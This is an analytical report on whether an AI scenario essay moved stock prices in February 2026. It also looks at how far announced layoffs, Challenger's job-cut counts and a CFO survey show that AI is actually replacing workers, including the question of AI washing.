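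The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 822 points, or 1.7 percent, on Monday 23 February. The S&P 500 lost 1.04 percent and the Nasdaq 1.1 percent. Companies that AI might harm fell much further. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, reported that software shares fell 3.82 percent. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, listed DoorDash, KKR, Blackstone and American Express among the day's heavy losers. DoorDash and KKR appear in the essay, and American Express earns money from the kind of card fees shopping agents avoid in the scenario.

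Investors had other reasons to sell. On the previous Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. He announced a new 10 percent tariff the same day and raised it to 15 percent on Saturday. Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman Sachs, whom Edwards quotes, estimated that a further five-percentage-point rise in the effective tariff rate would cut US economic growth in 2026 by 0.4 points.

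Some of the largest falls also had separate causes. *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) linked IBM's fall to an Anthropic announcement. The other explanations in the table come from *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026).

| Company | Fall on 23 February | News besides the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4 percent | Disappointing trial of a weight-loss drug |
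| IBM | 13.15 percent | New programming features in Anthropic's Claude Code |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8 percent | Anthropic's new tool for finding security flaws in software |
| AppLovin | 9.1 percent | General worry about AI competitors |
| United Airlines | 5.2 percent | A snowstorm in the Northeast |

Anthropic's new products had little to do with food delivery or credit cards. Tariffs could hurt DoorDash and American Express by leaving shoppers with less money, but they would hurt most retailers too. The falls in these two companies' shares are therefore the best sign that the essay itself moved some prices.

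The timing of the fall is weaker evidence of its cause. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, wrote that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before fears about AI spread from software companies to financial ones. Investors had known about the 15 percent tariff since Saturday, so a fall that began after the opening points slightly toward AI, but the essay had also been public since Sunday. The Financial Times, which Edwards quotes, thought an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall", probably for reasons beyond AI.

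### What an event study can separate

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. In a common version, used in *Twitter Sentiment around the Earnings Announcement Events* (2016), researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract the return they would expect, given what the market did, from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, and its sum over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

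Suppose software shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. When the market falls by 1.04 percent, they should fall by about 1.25 percent. On 23 February they fell by 3.82 percent, so their abnormal return was about −2.6 percent.

This calculation removes most of the effect of the tariffs, provided they hurt software companies about as much as other companies. It cannot separate the essay's effect from that of Anthropic's announcements, because both were bad news for software companies at the same time. It also removes any effect the essay had on the whole market, which is a serious limitation because mass unemployment would hurt nearly every company that sells to consumers.

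Measuring a market reaction over a longer period captures more unrelated news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined an event on 24 February using that day and the trading days before and after it, so its results include the fall on the 23rd. Trading volume roughly doubled among the service vendors in the study, but it also doubled in the comparison group, so the reaction was not confined to the companies that the researchers expected AI to affect.

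Even if the essay caused the market's entire fall, investors gave the scenario little weight. In the scenario, the S&P 500 drops 38 percent from a peak near 8,000 to about 4,960, which is 28 percent below its level on the Friday before the essay. A fall of 1.04 percent would then mean that investors raised their estimate of the scenario's probability by less than 4 percentage points (1.04/28 is 0.037). This figure is rough because it ignores the time until 2028 and treats the scenario as the only alternative to business as usual, but it is well below van Geelen's own estimate of 10 to 15 percent.

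### Block's jump

Block's shares closed at $54.53 on 26 February, after gaining 5 percent that day. Block then released its results and announced the layoffs, and the shares rose about 24 percent in late trading. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, reported a price of nearly $69, about 26 percent above the close. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI creates jobs*, Block's shares had fallen 35 percent since October, while bitcoin, in which Block had a large stake, had lost about half its value in six months. Even after the 24 percent rise, the shares were about 19 percent below their October price.

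Analysts told Kurtenbach that investors bought the shares because they expected the job cuts to raise profits. Block had also just reported fast growth, though, and forecast more for 2026. An event study would show an abnormal return close to the full 24 percent gain, but it could not separate the effect of the layoffs from that of the strong results.

Block's November results offer a rough comparison. On 3 November it reported earnings above analysts' forecasts and raised its outlook. The shares rose 15.3 percent the next day to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), which cautioned that nobody could reliably attribute the move to a single event. Moadel's *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (2026) explained the rise without mentioning the smaller round of layoffs that Block began that day. Moadel noted that PayPal and SoFi rose about 4 percent, so Block gained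 roughly 11 percentage points more than two of its closest rivals, despite disclosing a tentative $764 million settlement with the Justice Department over Bank Secrecy Act charges.

If good results can raise Block's shares by 15 percent, they could explain a large part of the rise in February. The comparison is imperfect, because investors in November may also have been rewarding Block for doing well with fewer employees.

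The 24 percent rise from $54.53 added about $8 billion to Block's market value, 16 to 18 times the $450 million to $500 million the company expected the restructuring to cost. This estimate assumes about 615 million shares, a figure calculated from Block's third-quarter profit of $566 million, or $0.92 a share.

The expected savings alone could justify most of the jump in Block's share price. If Block saved $850 million every year, the middle of its projected range, the savings would be worth about $6.4 billion, assuming a 25 percent tax rate and a 10 percent required return. Subtracting the cost of the layoffs leaves roughly $6 billion. Investors could have made this calculation without any view about AI. Shareholders gain just as much when a company dismisses people it never needed as when AI takes over their work, so the jump doesn't show whether Block had overhired.

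### The incentive to announce AI layoffs

The rise in Block's share price worried people who doubted the company's explanation for the layoffs. Many executives own shares in their companies or receive them as part of their pay, so if investors reward AI layoffs, executives have a reason to announce more of them whether or not AI can do the work. The share price rises at once, but it may take a year or more to discover that customers are waiting longer or products are getting worse.

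Executives also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, called AI "the least bad reason companies can use" in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*. Blaming tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration, and blaming weak sales may lead investors to sell the company's shares. Built In also cites a survey in which nearly 60 percent of respondents said they emphasized AI when explaining job cuts or reduced hiring because people viewed it more favorably than financial constraints.

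That survey is good evidence that the incentive changes how companies explain layoffs, but much weaker evidence that it increases the number of people they lay off, since a company short of money would have to cut costs whatever reason it gave.

The incentive could also weaken as more companies act on it. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School documented companies that announced layoffs to raise their share price and never fully carried them out. According to *Why blaming AI for layoffs is rational corporate behaviour*, a blog post by the software vendor SoftwareSeni, investors stopped rewarding these "phantom layoffs" once they noticed the pattern. Layoffs attributed to AI are harder to expose, because the employees do leave and only the explanation may be false.

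### Whether investors usually reward AI layoffs

Investors were already skeptical of layoff announcements before Block's. Clifford (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that, according to the bank, shares had recently fallen by an average of 2 percent when companies attributed layoffs to harmless causes such as automation. Shares fell further when companies described the cuts as restructuring. Goldman's analysts suspected that investors did not believe the explanations. The companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in debt and interest costs than comparable companies, and slower growth in profits.

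This may be why investors reacted differently to Block. It was growing quickly and had just raised its forecast, so they had less reason to read the layoffs as a sign of trouble. A struggling company that made the same announcement could not count on the same response.

The broadest study covers five years of announcements by US public companies. Mark Ma, who co-wrote it, said in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero. Share prices fell or barely moved after more than half of the announcements, though Ma named Block as an exception. He thinks layoffs do hidden harm, because employees who fear for their jobs become hostile to AI and less productive with it. A simpler explanation may be that investors already expected the cuts, so prices rose beforehand and barely moved on the day of the announcement.

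A count by CNBC has attracted more attention but is less informative. Of 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, which is close to what tossing a coin would produce. Those 13 had fallen by about 25 percent on average, but that figure leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) nevertheless concluded in its headline that investors had long since stopped believing in AI cost-cutting.

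The individual cases are also hard to interpret. Briefs, a newsletter that relayed the count, gave these examples:

| Company | Layoffs | Share price change by mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nike | Nearly 800 distribution workers, January 2026 | −35 percent |
| Salesforce | 4,000 workers, September 2025 | −32 percent |
| Fiverr | 30 percent of staff | −54 percent |

None of these figures is adjusted for movements in the market or the industry over the same months. Nike laid off a small fraction of its workforce, which can hardly explain why it lost a third of its value. Investors had been selling off shares in software companies such as Salesforce for fear that AI would take their customers. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, faces a similar threat. AI may well have caused much of the fall in Salesforce's and Fiverr's shares, but by threatening their sales rather than through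 the layoffs.

Investors do not reward every AI layoff, and an executive who expected a gain like Block's would usually be disappointed. This weakens the incentive argument but does not refute it, because executives may remember Block's $8 billion gain and never see the average. Ma also found that AI layoffs became more frequent as companies announced more AI investments, even though neither kind of announcement reliably raised share prices. Some companies cut jobs first to free up money for AI, and for many of them saving on wages is evidently reason enough.

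### Prices in late 2026 and future employment

Block's shares were at $87.63 on 4 November, 61 percent above their price just before the February announcement, and the company was worth about $20 billion more. The wider market rose much less. On 4 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,297, about 7 percent above its close on 23 February, and the Dow closed at 50,761, about 4 percent higher. A week earlier, on 27 November, the Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were both heading for their weakest November in 18 years.

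By early December investors had nearly the opposite worry about AI. They were selling shares in the companies that supply it, whereas in February they had sold shares in companies it might replace. The selling followed media reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below its target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 7.8 percent on 4 December, partly because of a late financial filing, and that Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Most shares outside technology held up better. If employers were rapidly replacing office workers with AI, its suppliers' revenue ought to be growing fast. But OpenAI is only one supplier, and its customers may have moved to competitors.

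Share prices are a poor guide to employment because they depend on expected profits, which can rise or fall when people lose their jobs. CitriniResearch and InvestorPlace imagined similar unemployment rates, but the S&P 500 falls 38 percent in Citrini's scenario and climbs as high as 9,000 in InvestorPlace's forecast.

The jump in Block's share price is, if anything, mild evidence that investors did not expect Citrini's crisis. A wave of layoffs big enough to cause a recession would hurt Block's payments and lending businesses. Investors who thought Block had started such a wave would have had good reason to avoid its shares, although some may have hoped to sell before the damage appeared.

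Falling share prices can also reduce employment directly, by making households and companies more cautious. Mei estimated that a 10 percent fall lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would have lowered economic growth that year by about half a percentage point. By the same ratio, the fall on 23 February would have lowered growth by about 0.05 percentage points if prices had stayed down.

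## Lists and counts: layoffs blamed on AI across companies

On X, the cryptocurrency newsletter Milk Road replied to Dorsey's announcement with a long list of layoffs and wrote that AI was replacing jobs on a mass scale across the United States. According to NDTV's *Viral Layoff List Links AI To Mass US Job Cuts*, the list named Amazon, Intel, Microsoft, Citigroup, Nissan and UPS. It also included more than 300,000 federal jobs, which Milk Road attributed to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program. Lists like this are persuasive because, unlike Block's results alone, they seem to show many employers doing the same thing.

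### What the employers had announced

NDTV compared the post with company statements and found that many of the companies had blamed weak demand, high costs or overhiring during the pandemic. The table gives the main entries as the employers described them.

| Employer | Announced | Jobs | Where | Stage in February 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October 2025, January 2026 | 14,000 and 16,000 | Worldwide | Under way | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy |
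| Intel | July 2025 | About 24,000 | Worldwide | Largely complete | Lower costs after heavy losses |
| Microsoft | May and July 2025 | About 15,000 | Worldwide | Largely complete | Reorganization, fewer managers |
| Citigroup | January 2024 | 20,000 by the end of 2026 | Worldwide | Under way | A simpler organization |
| Nissan | May 2025 | 20,000 by March 2028 | Worldwide | Under way | Weak sales, factory closures |
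| UPS | October 2025 | 48,000 | Mostly US | Largely complete | Fewer parcels, closed buildings |
| UPS | January 2026 | Up to 30,000 | Mostly US | Planned | Fewer parcels from Amazon |
| Federal government | 2025 | About 300,000 | US | Largely complete | A smaller government |

These entries add up to about 487,000 jobs, more than 60 percent of them in the federal government. Only Amazon's October message mentioned AI prominently, but Andy Jassy told analysts a few days later that the cut was mainly about the company's culture. Even if AI caused all 14,000 of those layoffs, it would account for about 3 percent of the total.

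Citigroup announced its planned job cuts in January 2024, long before AI agents could do much office work. Nissan is a Japanese carmaker closing factories in several countries. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* reported that about 34,000 of the 48,000 jobs UPS cut were operational, such as driving and warehouse work. Without the federal cuts, the Citigroup and Nissan cuts, and UPS's operational jobs, the total falls from 487,000 to about 83,000, and many of those jobs were outside the United States.

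The federal entry's figure of more than 300,000 jobs cut by DOGE is roughly right, although NDTV doubted the entry, noting that no official source had confirmed the number. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) records 284,827 announced government job cuts in the first five months of 2025, and Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025) attributed nearly 30 percent of all cuts announced that year to DOGE and its effects. The entry is misleading because the administration had set out to shrink the government regardless of what AI could do.

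Rumors also added to the impression of a wave of layoffs. In March, an X account called Tech Layoff Tracker posted that Amazon's January layoffs were only "Phase One" and that internal documents showed plans for another 14,000 cuts in the second quarter. The account cited anonymous managers and wrote that two or three senior engineers using AI were replacing whole teams in Amazon's cloud business. *Amazon To Reportedly Lay Off 14,000 More Employees In Q2* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Amazon had not responded.

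Kanchwala thought the claim fitted an earlier Reuters report that Amazon planned to cut 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds. But October's 14,000 job cuts and January's 16,000 already add up to 30,000, so the rumored 14,000 may be the October figure again. The account also put Amazon's salary savings at $280 million in that quarter alone. Most US employees affected in January had 90 days to find another job within Amazon, presumably on full pay, so the company could have saved little on their salaries before April.

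Lists based on legally required layoff notices are more reliable. Under federal and state WARN laws, larger employers must usually announce a mass layoff 60 days ahead and give the number of jobs, the place and the date. Blake (2026) used these notices in *List of companies laying off employees in December* to find more than 4,000 job losses scheduled for December 2026. The ice cream maker Dreyer's accounted for 2,346 of them and the cable company Comcast for 875. These lists leave out small layoffs, and most states do not ask employers whether AI was a reason.

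### How Challenger counts job cuts

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced, partly from notices filed with state labor departments, and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It has had a separate category for AI since 2023.

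Challenger's May report lists 23 reasons for job cuts, including AI and avian flu, plus a category for employers that gave none. The numbers for each category add up to the total, so Challenger counts each job only once. Many employers give several reasons, so Challenger must choose one or divide the jobs among them. The 52,249 cuts it listed under restructuring through May, or the 32,659 under cost-cutting, may therefore include some in which AI played a part.

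An announced job cut may not put anyone out of work. CME Group (2025), which runs financial exchanges and publishes notes on economic data, explains that employers may be eliminating vacancies or dropping plans to hire. They may also make the cuts much later, or never. CME Group (2026) also advises caution, because Challenger does not separate layoffs planned for the near future from those planned for later. Some of the cuts are early retirements.

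The Spokesman-Review reported in late 2025 that labor market watchers had played down Challenger's figures because the figures had rarely predicted where the job market was heading.

### AI's share of announced cuts

In 2025 employers attributed about 5 percent of announced job cuts to AI. Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026) reported that the share was 10 percent in February 2026 and 25 percent in March, when AI became the most common reason for the first time that year. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the latest figures, for November.

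| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
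| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI figures for June and for August and September come from subtracting the published months from Challenger's running totals.

Employers attributed 31,039 of 153,074 cuts (20 percent) to AI in October 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). That month accounted for more than half of the AI total for 2025. AI's share then fell before it rose again in the spring. When the March figure came out, 4 Corner Resources (2026), a staffing firm, wrote that AI's share had gone from 5 to 10 to 25 percent within months and that the trend was "hard to dismiss", but this compares an average for a whole year with single months.

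One large company can change a month's figure substantially. If Challenger attributed Block's layoffs to AI, as Dorsey did, they made up about 85 percent of the AI cuts in February. In that case, commentators who cited Block and the February figure as separate signs of a trend were largely counting the same jobs twice.

The drop after May is also hard to explain by what AI could do, because AI did not get worse at office work between July and October. The mix of companies announcing cuts did change. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, called those months quiet and said AI was "back in a big way" in November. He noted that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing it.

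Much of November's increase may come from a single plan. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 16,807 cuts by consumer products companies, the most in any month since at least 2012. Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Ohio's total rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger sometimes assigns cuts to the location of a company's headquarters, so Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of that rise. If so, one month's figure includes several years of planned cuts, many of them in factories and distribution rather than offices.

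The insurance figure better fits the fear of white-collar job loss. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, more than in any month of the 2008 financial crisis, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its cuts. Much insurance work is reading claims and policies, which current models do well. But 5,711 cuts are few for such a large industry.

### Announced cuts and ordinary layoffs

The US government's monthly survey of job turnover has recorded roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in recent years. Employers attributed an average of about 12,900 job cuts a month to AI from January to November, less than 1 percent of that number. Even in May, the share was about 2 percent.

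Unemployment claims give a similar picture. 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, reported that 197,000 people filed new claims in the week ending 26 September, close to the lowest number since 1969. Even that low number was higher than the number of job cuts employers had linked to AI in eleven months.

The 21 percent in Challenger's count is a share of announced cuts only, and most layoffs, such as a restaurant letting two waiters go, are never announced. Small employers may also be replacing people with AI without telling anyone, but AI would have to cause about 170,000 layoffs a month, 13 times the monthly average in Challenger's count, to account for even a tenth of ordinary layoffs.

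Total announced cuts fell 41 percent from the first eleven months of 2025, mostly because the federal cuts ended. Blumenfeld puts government cuts at 23,794 in 2026, down 92 percent, which implies nearly 300,000 a year earlier. Outside government, announced cuts fell 23 percent, from about 873,000 to 669,000. A wave of AI layoffs should have raised this number unless other layoffs fell by more.

The overall job market did not look like the start of a wave of layoffs either. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

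### Whether other companies followed Block

Dorsey predicted in February that most companies would reach his conclusion within a year. Several technology companies have since made cuts and linked them to AI. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, lists Snap and Atlassian alongside Block.

Atlassian, an Australian company that sells software for planning office work, announced in March that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10 percent of its staff, to spend more on AI and on selling to large customers. In April Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16 percent, and said AI was reducing repetitive work. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would cut roughly 8,000 jobs, or about 10 percent, to offset its other investments while it was spending heavily on AI.

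Oracle also cut thousands of jobs in the spring while borrowing heavily to build data centers. Microsoft offered buyouts to some long-serving American employees, a much milder step than a mass layoff. None of these companies cut a share of its workforce close to Block's 40 percent.

InvestorPlace's prediction has held up best among financial technology companies like Block, where it expected competition to spread layoffs first. These companies announced 15,034 job cuts through November, about three and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. They announced 5,731 of these cuts in May, and most of the companies involved cited AI. The increase gives InvestorPlace's argument some support, but the industry is small and accounts for about 2 percent of all announced cuts this year.

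Dorsey was talking about companies in general, though. The United States has about 72 million management and professional jobs. If the employers of half those workers cut 40 percent of them, 14.4 million jobs would disappear. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI through November are about 1 percent of that number, and they include factory jobs and plans that run to 2030.

So far, many more companies have adopted Dorsey's explanation for layoffs than have made cuts as deep as his. For his prediction to come true by its deadline in late February 2027, other companies would have to make very deep cuts in the next three months. However, AI has become much more capable since he made the prediction, and companies could also follow him without announcing layoffs, by not replacing people who leave.

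### What employers mean by an AI layoff

Companies that cite AI mean different things by it. Some mean that AI now does the work. Snap's statement about repetitive tasks and Block's account of its engineers come closest to this. Andy Challenger, quoted by CFO Dive (2026), said in the spring that AI was visibly replacing jobs at technology companies, where it can take over programming. In other industries, he said, AI could not replace jobs completely but was still leading to job losses.

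Other employers expect AI to do the work later. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, and Dorsey relied partly on tools that were still improving. If the tools arrive as planned, these layoffs will have the same result as those in which AI already does the work. Otherwise, the employer will have to hire again, overload its remaining staff or provide a worse service.

A third group of companies, to which Meta and Atlassian largely belong, cuts jobs to pay for AI. A Meta employee may lose a job because the company wants to buy more chips, even if AI can do none of that employee's work. Andy Challenger said of the April figures that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is" (CME Group, 2026). In May, technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts and 11,250 planned hires, so at least part of the industry was changing whom it employed as well as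 how many.

These differences affect how long the job losses might last. When AI does the work, the job is probably gone for good, and any resulting unemployment is structural. When a company cuts jobs to pay for data centers, it may hire again once it finishes building them or if investors lose patience with the spending. The economic effect also differs, because the money goes to chipmakers, builders and power companies, which employ people too.

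Some announcements fit more than one description. A company can automate part of its customer support, expect to automate the rest, and spend the savings on computing. Challenger's AI category includes all of these cases, so its total would not measure how many people AI has replaced even if every company gave its reasons honestly.

### AI washing

A company that openly cuts jobs to pay for chips is not AI washing, because it isn't using AI to hide another reason. But if it implies that software now does those jobs, it gives a false impression. Critics often use the term for both cases, which makes AI washing look more common than it may be.

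The figures on announced cuts give some support to the suspicion that companies are blaming AI for layoffs they would once have put down to restructuring or a weak economy. Between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 while all other cuts outside government fell by roughly 290,000, as we would expect if companies had only changed the reason they gave.

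In May, Challenger named technology companies as the main ones citing AI, but their total cuts rose by only about 25,000 over the year. If most of the additional 88,000 AI cuts were in technology, many of them must have replaced cuts that these companies would earlier have attributed to other causes. The figures don't establish whether companies only changed their explanations or finished correcting their pandemic hiring just as AI began to replace people.

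Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, on the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her statement is evidence against a huge wave of AI layoffs, but there could still have been tens of thousands, since that many would barely change the totals for a labor force of 170 million. Skanda Amarnath, who runs the research group Employ America, told Fortune (2026) in June that he saw no obvious AI explanation for the recent improvement in the job market. He attributed most of it to two forces unrelated to AI, one of which was that employers were resuming hiring they had put off for years.

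The survey cited by Built In showed that employers have a motive for AI washing. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* mentions the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600 percent after it announced a move from footwear to AI. Few companies can expect a similar gain. Mark Ma's finding that share prices barely react to AI layoffs suggests that the reward is usually small, but executives also have little to lose by adding AI to an announcement.

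Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its WARN notice form whether technology or automation contributed to the layoff. In the first year, hardly any answered yes. Some may have thought that AI's role was too indirect to report. But if AI were clearly doing the work of the people they dismissed, more employers should have said so, because a false answer on an official form carries more risk than a vague press release.

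Employers also have reasons to leave AI out of layoff announcements, since customers and remaining employees may resent it and politicians may take an interest. Amazon's January message and Block's November message, for example, did not mention AI. Challenger's count would miss cuts like these if it relied on the stated reason, which may partly offset any overcounting caused by AI washing.

The case that AI is replacing workers is strongest in programming, where Block and other companies have reported large gains in output. It is weaker for the middle managers, recruiters and marketers who lost their jobs in the same layoffs. AI washing in the strict sense probably explains part of the rise in cuts attributed to AI, especially at companies that had already decided to shrink. AI did influence many of the other cuts, but because companies hoped it would replace workers later or needed money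 to pay for it, rather than because it could already do the work.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would replace voluntary announcements with compulsory reports. Listed companies and federal agencies would report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter. The department could extend the requirement to some large private companies and would publish summaries of the reports.

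Each employer would report how many people it had laid off substantially because AI replaced or automated their work, how many it had hired because of AI, how many it was retraining, and how many vacancies it had decided not to fill. The vacancy figure could be the most useful, because an employer can shrink for years by not replacing people who leave, and press releases seldom mention it.

Compulsory reporting would discourage companies from exaggerating, since few lawyers would let them send the government a number they could not defend. It might also encourage them to report nothing, as most did in New York. The word "substantially" leaves them a lot of discretion. A company that cut jobs to pay for data centers could truthfully say that AI had replaced nobody, and one that expected AI to take over the work later would have to decide whether that counted. The bill would produce better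 data if the department asked separately about jobs AI has already replaced, jobs it is expected to replace, and jobs cut to pay for it.

Interest in the subject has grown since Hawley and Warner introduced the bill. In July 2026, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) described a bipartisan pair of senators pressing for more information on AI and work. In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The Hawley–Warner bill had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

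## Surveys: employers' plans and the public's worry

Surveys can cover layoffs that employers are planning but have not announced. In March, Angelo (2026) reported in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* that chief financial officers expected AI to eliminate about 502,000 American jobs in 2026, compared with about 55,000 AI layoffs that employers announced in 2025.

### The survey of financial executives

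The 502,000 figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a working paper released that month by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization. Most of its authors work at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The paper is based on a survey of nearly 750 senior financial executives, or 734 in the version revised in May. Half of the companies in the sample had 118 employees or fewer.

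The executives answered the survey between November 2025 and mid-January 2026, before Citrini's essay and Block's layoffs. Baslandze and colleagues asked how they expected their company's use of AI to affect its total employment over the next 12 months. The executives chose from seven answers, ranging from an increase of more than 10 percent to a decrease of more than 10 percent. The researchers gave each answer a number, usually the middle of its range, so a decrease of 1 to 5 percent became 3 percent. They counted any decrease of more than 10 percent as 15 percent, which would understate a cut as deep as Block's.

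After weighting the answers to match the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimated a net loss of 501,836 jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4 percent of the workforce. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services, a group that includes health care and education, account for about three quarters of the loss. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7 percent, while smaller ones expected a very slight increase.

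#### Why a ninefold rise can be small

Angelo put total employment at about 125 million jobs. The 55,000 AI layoffs of 2025 were 0.04 percent of that, and nine times as many, or 502,000, would be 0.4 percent. If all 502,000 people stayed out of work and kept looking, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Citrini's scenario requires about 20 times as many people out of work.

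The two numbers also measure different things. The 55,000 is the number of job cuts that employers publicly blamed on AI, while the 502,000 is a net change in employment, which includes jobs that companies never fill and subtracts jobs they add because of AI. In the survey, both large and small companies reported that AI had reduced their employment by about 0.01 percent in 2025. Large companies expected a reduction of 0.7 percent in 2026, which is seventy times as large, but such multiples are not very informative when the starting number is close to zero.

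The share is small this year but could grow. Another ninefold rise in 2027 would mean the loss of 4.5 million jobs, or 3.6 percent of the total. John Graham, a co-author who directs Duke University's survey of financial executives, told Angelo that the result was not "the doomsday job scenario" but declined to rule out larger losses after 2026.

The headline's claim that executives had admitted this privately is misleading, because the Richmond Fed (2025) had already published the main finding in December. It wrote that companies did not expect AI investment to have much effect on the number of employees in 2026. The day after Angelo's article appeared, the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) again described "little evidence" of AI-driven employment declines in the near term.

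Angelo also reported that 44 percent of the executives planned AI-related job cuts. That figure comes from an open-ended question about the roles of employees whom AI tools had replaced or would replace. Half of the companies said there were none, and 6 percent were unsure. The question did not separate past from future replacements or set a deadline. An executive who wrote "data entry" might have planned to give those employees other work, so the 44 percent does not measure how many companies were planning layoffs.

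#### Which jobs, and how much productivity

The executives expected clerical workers to lose the most, with routine clerical work shrinking by more than two percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028. Baslandze and colleagues also compared how often executives described AI as replacing each kind of work and how often they described it as improving that work. For office and administrative support, executives mentioned replacement twice as often as improvement. For computer and information technology jobs, which include programming, they mentioned replacement about six times for every ten mentions of improvement. For management, they mentioned it about once for every seven. Executives therefore expected some white-collar job losses, but not the broad collapse that Suleyman's and Citrini's warnings suggested.

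Executives estimated how much AI had raised output per worker, and the researchers also calculated the productivity gain by subtracting AI's effect on employment from its effect on revenue. For example, if AI raises a company's revenue by 1 percent and reduces its staff by 0.5 percent, the calculated gain is 1.5 percent.

| Average productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
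| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Calculated from revenue and employment | 0.6 percent | 1.8 percent |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gains are real but take time to show up in sales. They point out that the gain executives perceived in 2025 is close to the calculated gain for 2026. But optimism could produce the same pattern, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. Even the highest figure in the table is far below the 50 percent gain in InvestorPlace's undated forecast.

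Most companies were also spending too little on AI to replace many people. The median company planned to spend $35,000 on it in 2026, less than a typical office worker's salary. The companies that reported the largest productivity gains tended to use AI to develop products or reach customers, which can raise revenue without eliminating jobs.

The executives in this survey have a good record of forecasting their own sales, prices and wages, although they missed the strong recovery of 2021. They have no such record on AI, and they answered before most of the past year's progress in AI agents.

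A later round of the same survey ran from 17 February to 5 March, so some of its 473 respondents had probably heard about Block's layoffs. *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026), from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that hiring expectations held up, though companies were hiring more to replace people who had left than to fill new positions. Dorsey's announcement did not immediately change executives' plans.

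### Cuts already made and cuts expected

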